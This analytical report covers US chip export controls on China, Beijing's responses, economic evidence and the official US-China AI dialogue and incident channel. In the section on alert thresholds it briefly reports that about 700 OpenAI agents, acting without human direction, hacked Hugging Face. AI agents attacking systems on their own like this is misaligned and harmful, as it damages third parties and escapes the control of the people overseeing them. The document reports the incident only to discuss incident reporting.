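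On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, and Nvidia's B200 is far above them.

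The exporter must show that the order will not delay chips for American customers or take up factory capacity needed to make them. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users based in China and several other countries. Samples from each shipment must also be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory.

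Chips made in Taiwan therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, which lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the chip rule and the tariff decisions of the same week complement each other.

The rule left the presumption of denial in place for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of being allowed to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia. The Chinese government was in any case reluctant to let its companies buy them.

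### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent American chips over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia's best chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a lab in Beijing.

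The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice indirectly. BIS still regulates the chips, although some reports describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. This approach may reflect doubts about BIS's powers. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* connects the bill to what many see as a gap in the bureau's authority.

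"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. By the figures above, a data centre exceeds that threshold when it provides such companies with 758 H200s or 334 B200s, which is small for frontier training. If GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s, as outsiders estimate, their combined TPP was about 125 million, ten times the threshold. The rule will therefore affect much ordinary commercial computing as well as attempts to train the best models.

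Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against evasion. Operators must add up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as one system. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips, or if the American chips are inside foreign-made servers. The threshold seems to let a company rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, though training one large model across them would be slow and awkward.

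Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that there is an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This fits the aim of hindering the development of advanced models rather than all Chinese use of AI.

Besides the remote-access test, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The government considers the risk of diversion from these countries unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. A Malaysian cloud company therefore faces a burden that an American competitor in the same city mostly avoids. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

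Other provisions address the risk that a Chinese company will order chips under another company's name. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC discovered that a processor it had made for another customer was in a Huawei product. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do so, for example, if BIS has approved the chip's designer or if a trusted packager confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be restricted.

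The November rule narrows these options depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The South Korean article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the US government has largely closed the fast track through approved packagers, to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. Samsung's contract manufacturing business and Korean packagers may suffer.

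Most of the rule applied at once, but a few dates come later:

- **21 December 2026:** chips already on their way on 19 November must arrive by this date, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research company of that name.
- **31 December 2026:** under an April rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), this is the last day for chip designers to apply for approved status.
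- **19 January 2027:** public comments close.
- **17 February 2027:** data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence to continue, or "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes both the text and the decision to issue it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick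 might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Even the enforcement of existing controls may therefore depend partly on the state of relations.

### How much gets through

Chinese companies began getting around the controls early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted speech-recognition company, rented access to A100s through third parties, and mentions accusations that the surveillance company SenseTime bought restricted parts through intermediaries. Renting was not necessarily illegal, and a new rule can close that kind of loophole, but stopping smuggling requires investigators.

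The Megaspeed case shows how slow investigations can be. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of the chips may have gone to China. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

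SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that equals roughly a million H100s, or a dozen sites the size of Huawei's in Horinger. Any estimate of smuggling is rough, but even a third of that amount would be large by Chinese standards. The controls have made American chips scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting off the supply. The remote-access rule may matter more. SemiAnalysis had already tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule's release.

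### Official reasons and safety reasons

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2022 rule, it said China could use advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, improve military planning and commit human rights abuses. A year later, the bureau gave China's military modernisation as its reason for the controls. The US also aimed to keep its lead from the start. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said it should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

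The diffusion rule had the widest range of stated reasons. In the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration warned that powerful AI could help hostile countries build weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. In the same document, the administration said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", which is a commercial and strategic aim.

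Under Trump, official explanations have put more emphasis on American leadership. The stated reason for the January 2026 rule is the need to keep the country's "technological superiority". The November rule, as Johnson quotes it, is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. Johnson connects it to growing fears about hacking and bioweapons, but this is the reporter's interpretation, not a quotation from the rule.

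These official reasons mostly concern what a hostile government could do with AI. People who work on AI safety have added arguments about accidents and loss of control. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies would slow them down for a few years, and that democracies could use this time to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls whether or not he is right, which is a reason for caution about his argument but doesn't refute it.

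Researchers have also argued that controlling chips is the most practical way to govern AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that large data centres are easy to detect, that governments can measure computing power and withhold it, and that only a few companies make the most advanced chips. None of this is true of algorithms, which anyone can copy.

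### Does that make them safety policy?

The argument that the controls are a safety measure is that fewer advanced chips in China should delay Chinese developers in reaching dangerous capabilities. Because those developers publish most of their best models, people who want to misuse the capabilities would also have to wait longer. When the American lead is six months, defenders have about six months between the first closed model that can carry out a new kind of cyberattack and an open model that can do the same. Restricted access to the closed model lets them use that time to repair software. A policy that lengthened the gap would make people safer even if that wasn't its purpose.

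Amodei's argument applies to loss of control only if American companies use the extra time to be careful. The controls may give them that time, but no chip rule requires them to use it for safety work. The export controls let an American laboratory buy as many chips as it can afford and train whatever it likes on them. Parrack proposes using the American lead to develop AI more slowly and carefully, but the US has adopted the controls without the slowdown.

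The conditions on H200 sales also look odd as safety policy. The American laboratory that tests the shipment checks whether the chips are as fast as the exporter says. Nobody has to test the models that the buyer trains on them, or promise to keep safeguards on those models, so a careful Chinese developer gets no advantage over a reckless one. Most of the other conditions protect the supply of chips to American customers. The government also collects a 25% tariff, which doesn't reduce any danger the chips might pose in China.

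The US has not made access to chips depend on how safely Chinese companies behave, and Lutnick's argument about keeping developers hooked was mainly about market share. Supporters of the sales could still argue that Chinese dependence on American chips gives the US some influence over how China develops AI.

The diffusion rule was closer to safety policy. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes how the rule let buyers obtain chips and advanced models if they accepted certain safety and security conditions. The rule's control on model weights also addressed the theft of a dangerous model, which chip limits cannot prevent. But its conditions dealt more with security than with how a model behaves, and the November 2026 rule repealed the weights control and most of the diffusion rule's other provisions.

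The controls are best described as national security and competition policy that may also have safety benefits. The benefit is most plausible for misuse, where a delay directly helps defenders. It is weaker for loss of control, because that danger comes from American as well as Chinese laboratories.

The controls may turn out to be more useful for supporting an agreement to limit AI training, a purpose US officials did not emphasise. To enforce the controls, governments and companies have to count computing power, identify who is using it and notice when data centres work together, and such an agreement would need much the same information. However, the US collects this information to restrict China's access to computing power, and collects it about Chinese customers rather than American laboratories. For the same methods to support a joint measure, American companies would have to accept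 similar scrutiny, and Beijing would have to trust a system that began as a way of denying it chips.

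## How has China answered the controls?

China first responded formally to the October 2022 chip rule by filing a complaint with the World Trade Organization that December. Since mid-2023 it has also limited exports of minerals that American factories need, investigated American chip companies and pressed its own companies to buy Chinese chips. The government rarely calls these steps retaliation. Its notices mostly cite national security and non-proliferation, much as the American rules do, so often the only evidence of retaliation is the timing.

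| Date | US act before it | China's step | China's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2023 | Chip rule of October 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying from the memory maker Micron | Security risks in Micron's products |
| 3 July 2023 | Same rule, nine months earlier | Licences for gallium and germanium | National security; no target country |
| 20 October 2023 | Wider chip rule, three days earlier | Licences for more types of graphite | National security |
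| 15 August 2024 | No obvious trigger | Licences for antimony | National security and non-proliferation; no target country |
| 3 December 2024 | Limits on chipmaking tools and memory, one day earlier | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | National security, with a complaint about US export controls |
| 9 December 2024 | Same limits, a week earlier | Antitrust investigation of Nvidia | Suspected breach of competition law |
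| 4 April 2025 | New tariffs, two days earlier | Licences for seven rare earths | National security and non-proliferation |
| 9 October 2025 | Rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, nine days earlier | Much wider rare-earth controls | Military use of Chinese rare earths abroad |
| 22 June 2026 | Longer Pentagon blacklist, two weeks earlier | Export controls on ten US companies | The blacklist |

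### From licences to a ban

From August 2023, China required export licences for 14 gallium and germanium products, according to Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023). The two metals go into specialised chips, many of them for military equipment. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that this was not a ban, that it targeted no country and that China had given notice in advance, according to Xinhua (2023). CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* nevertheless describes the move as retaliation for the October 2022 chip rule. That may be right, but China announced the controls a full nine months after that rule, and only days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, limited exports of chipmaking machines.

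The link between US controls and China's response is hard to doubt in December 2024. The day after the US restricted more chipmaking equipment and advanced memory, China's Ministry of Commerce, in its *Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and "superhard materials" to the United States. It also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed such goods from China to an American organisation. The US had long placed similar controls on its own technology after export. As CSIS points out, the ban was the first time China had aimed mineral limits at the United States alone.

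The ban did limited damage because China had sent no gallium or germanium metal, processed or unprocessed, to the US in the previous year. CSIS therefore calls the measure "largely symbolic". The earlier antimony licences had a greater effect, with Chinese shipments falling by 97% and prices rising by 200%. The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of its annual output.

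The ban may therefore have been mainly a warning. In *Shots fired*, its newsletter that week, the consultancy Trivium China (2024) asked whether the new American rules had gone further than Beijing would tolerate or had only given it an opportunity to show the incoming Trump administration the consequences of further pressure. China had already been preparing, having required exporters to report rare-earth shipments since late 2023 and recently revised its export control law.

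### A tariff fight that reached chips

China introduced export licences for rare earths in April 2025 in response to American tariffs. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, cars and weapons, and China dominates their processing. Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, and China brought in the licences two days later. It also barred sales of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to 16 American companies. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, describes the licences as retaliation for the chip limits, but the timing fits the tariffs much better. The shortages that followed threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

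Chip policy soon became part of the bargaining over tariffs and rare earths. In May the US restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again was also part of the deal over rare-earth magnets. The licensing rules China had used to answer tariffs therefore helped it win relief from chip controls, and its government had good reason to think they would work again.

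### Autumn 2025

The affiliates rule of 30 September 2025 extended the US Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed companies together owned at least half. Before then, a listed company could often buy American goods through a subsidiary with another name. Under the rule, a supplier owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another needed the same licences as its owners. The rule applied to many industries, but the list includes Huawei and many Chinese chip companies. China's commerce ministry said that the rule affected thousands of businesses.

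On 9 October China announced controls on certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The most ambitious part applied to goods made abroad. For example, a Japanese magnet worth $1,000 could need a Chinese licence if it contained $1 worth of listed Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would also decide case by case whether anyone could use these materials to develop the most advanced chips, or AI with possible military uses. China said it acted because foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users.

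The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on "critical software". China opened an antitrust investigation of the American chip company Qualcomm. On 12 October the commerce ministry defended its controls as lawful and complained that the US had introduced a series of restrictions, including the affiliates rule, since trade talks in Madrid a few weeks earlier.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. From 10 November the US suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its October package. The truce also covered tariffs, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

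The affiliates rule probably gave China a reason to use rare-earth controls it already had ready, or at least to use them then. The ministry cited the rule as a grievance, and the US later suspended it in exchange for China suspending the controls. But officials could hardly have drafted such a complicated package in the nine days after the rule came out, most of which fell during a Chinese national holiday. The rule was also not the only possible trigger, because the US was about to charge new port fees on Chinese ships.

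Both countries have since extended their suspensions until 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until then. China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls on the day the US extension took effect, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.

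That looks like the spiral model, in which one side's easing leads the other to ease. A deterrence theorist could reply that each side backed down out of fear of the other. Both governments also mostly gave up measures that were only weeks old. The US kept its main chip controls, and China kept its April rare-earth licences. The main exception is the December 2024 mineral ban, which China suspended even though the chip rules that provoked it remained in force, but China kept the part that bars dual-use exports to American military users.

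### Protests without penalties

Since the truce, China has protested against new American technology limits but has mostly not retaliated. In June 2026, after the US confirmed that its chip licences applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, the commerce ministry urged it to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Within days, the Pentagon added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies". China then imposed export controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, and openly called the controls a response to the list, as CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026) reported. In October, the ministry again only protested when the US told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

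The remote-access rule of November 2026 was a harder test because it came days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and threatened a large part of China's computing supply. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

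Chinese officials reacted angrily on 17 November. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. It promised countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

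A week later, China passed up an easy way to carry out the threat. It extended its suspension of the December 2024 mineral ban, which was due to end on 27 November, to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. It could have let the ban return without announcing anything new. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

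Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was separating the chip dispute from the trade truce while keeping a "re-escalation switch". Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient while different American agencies worked out what they wanted. Xi also has to prepare for a leadership congress in 2027. Trump had just lobbied Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang, who favours selling to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks this reassured Beijing, but there is no evidence that it affected the decision on minerals.

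By early December, China had gone almost three weeks without retaliating. It took one day to retaliate in December 2024 and two weeks in June 2026. China may still act, especially if the US enforces the rule strictly, but the delay is evidence against the idea that every chip control brings a countermeasure. China seems to retaliate when it also has something to gain from showing strength, and to hold back when it has a truce to protect.

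### Buying Chinese

China is also trying to become less dependent on American chips. Huawei designs the leading Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Using Epoch AI's conversion for Huawei's data centre in Horinger, the 600,000 chips would have the computing power of about 450,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than half the million or so H100s implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China.

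DeepSeek's experience shows that the Chinese chips were weakest at training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The company tried to train a new model on them, but after persistent technical problems it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference, which is easier. Export controls give companies a reason to put up with these problems, and the chips' software improves only if people use it and fix what breaks.

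The government has also pushed reluctant buyers toward domestic chips. In July 2025, weeks after the US agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged purchases, partly in reaction to Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, the Financial Times reported. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and by November new data centres with state funding had to use domestic AI chips.

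The same thing happened with the stronger H200. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said the US had seen "a paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China was trying to build its own supply and was "probably many years behind". The small number of orders does not show that demand was low, because the Chinese government had held up purchases.

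### Did the controls speed this up?

China began building its own chip industry long before the controls, though critics often say the controls pushed it to do so. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. The US had already blacklisted the company by then, so evidence from 2019 to 2022 can't show what China would have done without American pressure, as its ambitious plans of 2014 and 2015 can.

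However, those plans did not persuade many companies to buy Chinese AI chips. Nvidia still dominated the market before 2023, despite years of state support for its competitors. Domestic chipmakers have gained market share since then, partly because removing the largest seller raises everyone else's share even if they make no more chips. But Huawei's production did grow, and the controls gave it customers that subsidies had not.

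Other American rules, though, limit China's access to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. These limits make it harder for Huawei to produce more chips or better ones, which helps explain why its output is still so far behind Nvidia's. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips while making those chips harder to produce. It is much less certain whether China's industry is further ahead than it would have been without them.

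Loosening a control does not undo its effects. When the US offered to let China buy H20 and H200 chips, Chinese officials told companies not to buy them, which suggests that lack of access was not the only reason for China's push for self-reliance. The earlier controls may have convinced officials that the US would cut off supplies again, or officials may have wanted a domestic industry regardless.

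Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators largely agree that further curbs will only make China more self-sufficient. These commentators have an interest in telling Washington that its policy is futile. If the controls only made China stronger, its officials would have little reason to keep demanding that Washington lift them.

### What economists have measured

The best-known study of the cost to American companies is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, which Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors published through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024. They used supply-chain records to compare American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls with similar companies without such customers. After the controls, the affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what the wider market would predict, a combined loss of about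 $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell.

The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. Perhaps they feared those customers would be covered next, or found it too expensive to check each one. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries. So a control can separate the two economies more than its text requires, and Chinese companies that did nothing to prompt it can lose their suppliers.

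The $130 billion is how much investors thought the companies had lost, not a measure of lost sales. It covers the effects of controls on many kinds of Chinese companies, so it is not an estimate of what the AI chip rules alone cost.

A 2025 study by Laura Alfaro and colleagues examined patents and trade after China limited rare-earth exports around 2010. They found that industries outside China that relied heavily on rare earths went on to innovate and export more. This supports the claim that denying people a material encourages them to find substitutes, and it suggests that China's mineral controls could eventually weaken its own leverage. It is weaker evidence about advanced chips, which may be much harder to replace.

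None of this work measures how controls affect diplomacy. Crosignani and colleagues compare affected American companies with unaffected ones over the same period. If a control makes Beijing more hostile and this hurts every American company equally, the damage does not appear in the comparison. Share prices also can't show why Chinese officials chose to retaliate, or what they would have done if the US had not imposed the controls.

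Economists could not easily run the same kind of comparison on governments either. No unaffected pair of countries resembles the US and China closely enough, and the US often tightens its controls when relations are already deteriorating. In autumn 2025, a blacklist rule, port fees, a tariff threat and preparations for a summit all fell within about six weeks.

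## What have the official AI talks produced?

While restricting each other's access to technology, the two governments have also held talks on AI. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, and talks between scholars, former officials or companies Track II. These are the main Track I meetings on AI up to early December 2026:

| Meeting | Who took part | What they agreed on AI | What was missing |
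|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | To hold government talks on AI risks | Any limit on military AI |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | White House and State Department officials; China's foreign ministry and other agencies | Nothing; they exchanged views | A joint statement or a date for more talks |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A definition of control, and any way to check it |
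| 14–15 May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Nothing formal; they discussed an AI dialogue | The dialogue itself |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Bessent and Greer; He Lifeng | To keep talking; the US proposed an alert system | China's public agreement to the alert system |
| 24–25 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Triggers, staffing and response times |
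| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent | A published text |

### Biden's talks with China

Biden and Xi agreed to the first talks when they met near San Francisco. They also restored military contacts, some of which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. On AI, they promised only to talk, although the South China Morning Post had reported that they would promise to keep it out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads.

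The talks took six months to arrange and lasted one day. In Geneva, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's North America department. The Americans explained how they manage the risks of advanced AI and complained that China misuses the technology. The Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. But US officials had already said they would not negotiate over technology controls, the subject China cared about most. Officials later spoke of a second round, but none took place before Biden left office.

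Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima, at their last meeting while both were president. Both governments announced, in nearly the same words, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, but China had not. China had also suspended nuclear arms control talks with the US in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, so its agreement was a diplomatic success.

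However, the commitment required little of either country. As far as outsiders know, neither planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Each can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and a leader with only minutes to decide might have to trust the computer. A government that intended to rely heavily on AI in a nuclear crisis could have made the same promise, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

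### A restart led by economic officials

The next official talks on AI came more than two years after Geneva. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed the idea of an AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation found few major new deals from the visit and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. The two countries set up a forum that autumn, which partly supported Fudan's view.

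Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning a dialogue. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators responded that the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. This reaction fits one of the dangers described in the deterrence model, that a rival will take an offer to cooperate as a sign of weakness. But the Chinese government still accepted the offer.

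On 20 September Treasury Secretary Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Bessent argued that the world's two leading AI powers should be more open with each other, as they should be about any cross-border activity. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal, but China publicly accepted an incident channel six days later.

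Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 talks in Geneva, but Bessent and He mostly negotiate over trade. They have more access to their presidents, and they can keep AI on the agenda of meetings that both governments want for other reasons. But neither runs an agency that tests AI models or commands armed forces. The arrangement also ties the AI talks to the trade truce, so a new tariff dispute could interrupt them.

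### One dialogue with two names

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. But late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry published its own list the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with AI seventh of the eight items.

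Each government's text devotes three sentences to the dialogue and the channel:

| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
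| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the word "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology, as ChinaTechNews.com explained in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue's two names therefore don't reflect a dispute about what to discuss, and the American name doesn't limit it to superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

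The two governments give different accounts of whether they agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence" or "SI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text uses only "AI", and two days later a foreign ministry spokesperson referred to "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). The difference may be harmless, but it is a reason to be careful about promises that only one government has reported.

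Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted the September talks as the first. Neither text lists tasks for the dialogue. The AI passages contain no commitment to test models or limit military uses, and they don't repeat the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

The Chinese text also includes a plan, listed separately from the AI channel, for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Having separate channels could cause confusion if an AI system were involved in a military accident, because neither government has explained which channel it would use.

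### What would set off an alert?

Nobody has published rules for the incident channel. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other. In November Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, explain what would happen after an alert, or give a response time more specific than "prompt."

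An incident in July 2026 shows why the threshold for sending alerts matters. About 700 OpenAI agents, working without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, where many Chinese developers publish their models. The attack was not military, and the agents and the platform belonged to private companies, but Chinese companies had reason to worry about the security of their files there. Under a "national security" test, American officials could reasonably have decided not to send an alert, and Chinese officials could just as reasonably have felt they should have received one.

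Before the US government could report such an incident, OpenAI would also have to notice what its agents were doing, realize it was serious and tell officials, who would then have to agree on a message. A fast line between the two capitals wouldn't make up for a delay of days within the company. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were a key element missing from the proposal.

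The direct line between the US and China may not exist yet. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two sides had agreed to set one up, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), described the line as something the US hoped to build with China. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the line is operating.

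### Did Trump and Xi agree on military AI?

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. If both governments follow it, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

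But later in the interview Bessent described the agreement differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under his first version, a person would have to take part in every military decision an AI system made, including a drone's choice of target. Under the second, a general could order an attack and then let the drones choose targets themselves. Any military developing autonomous weapons would find the second version much easier to accept.

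The Chinese readout doesn't confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This fits what Bessent said, but Xinhua presented it as Xi's own view about AI in general. The readout contained nothing about military decisions. It did report a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so Chinese officials were willing to publish something both presidents had accepted.

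The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Chinese officials also left the notification mechanism out of their account of the New York talks, but in that case China confirmed the idea within a week. Nine days after Shenzhen, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Until China confirms that understanding, the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment, although it is much narrower.

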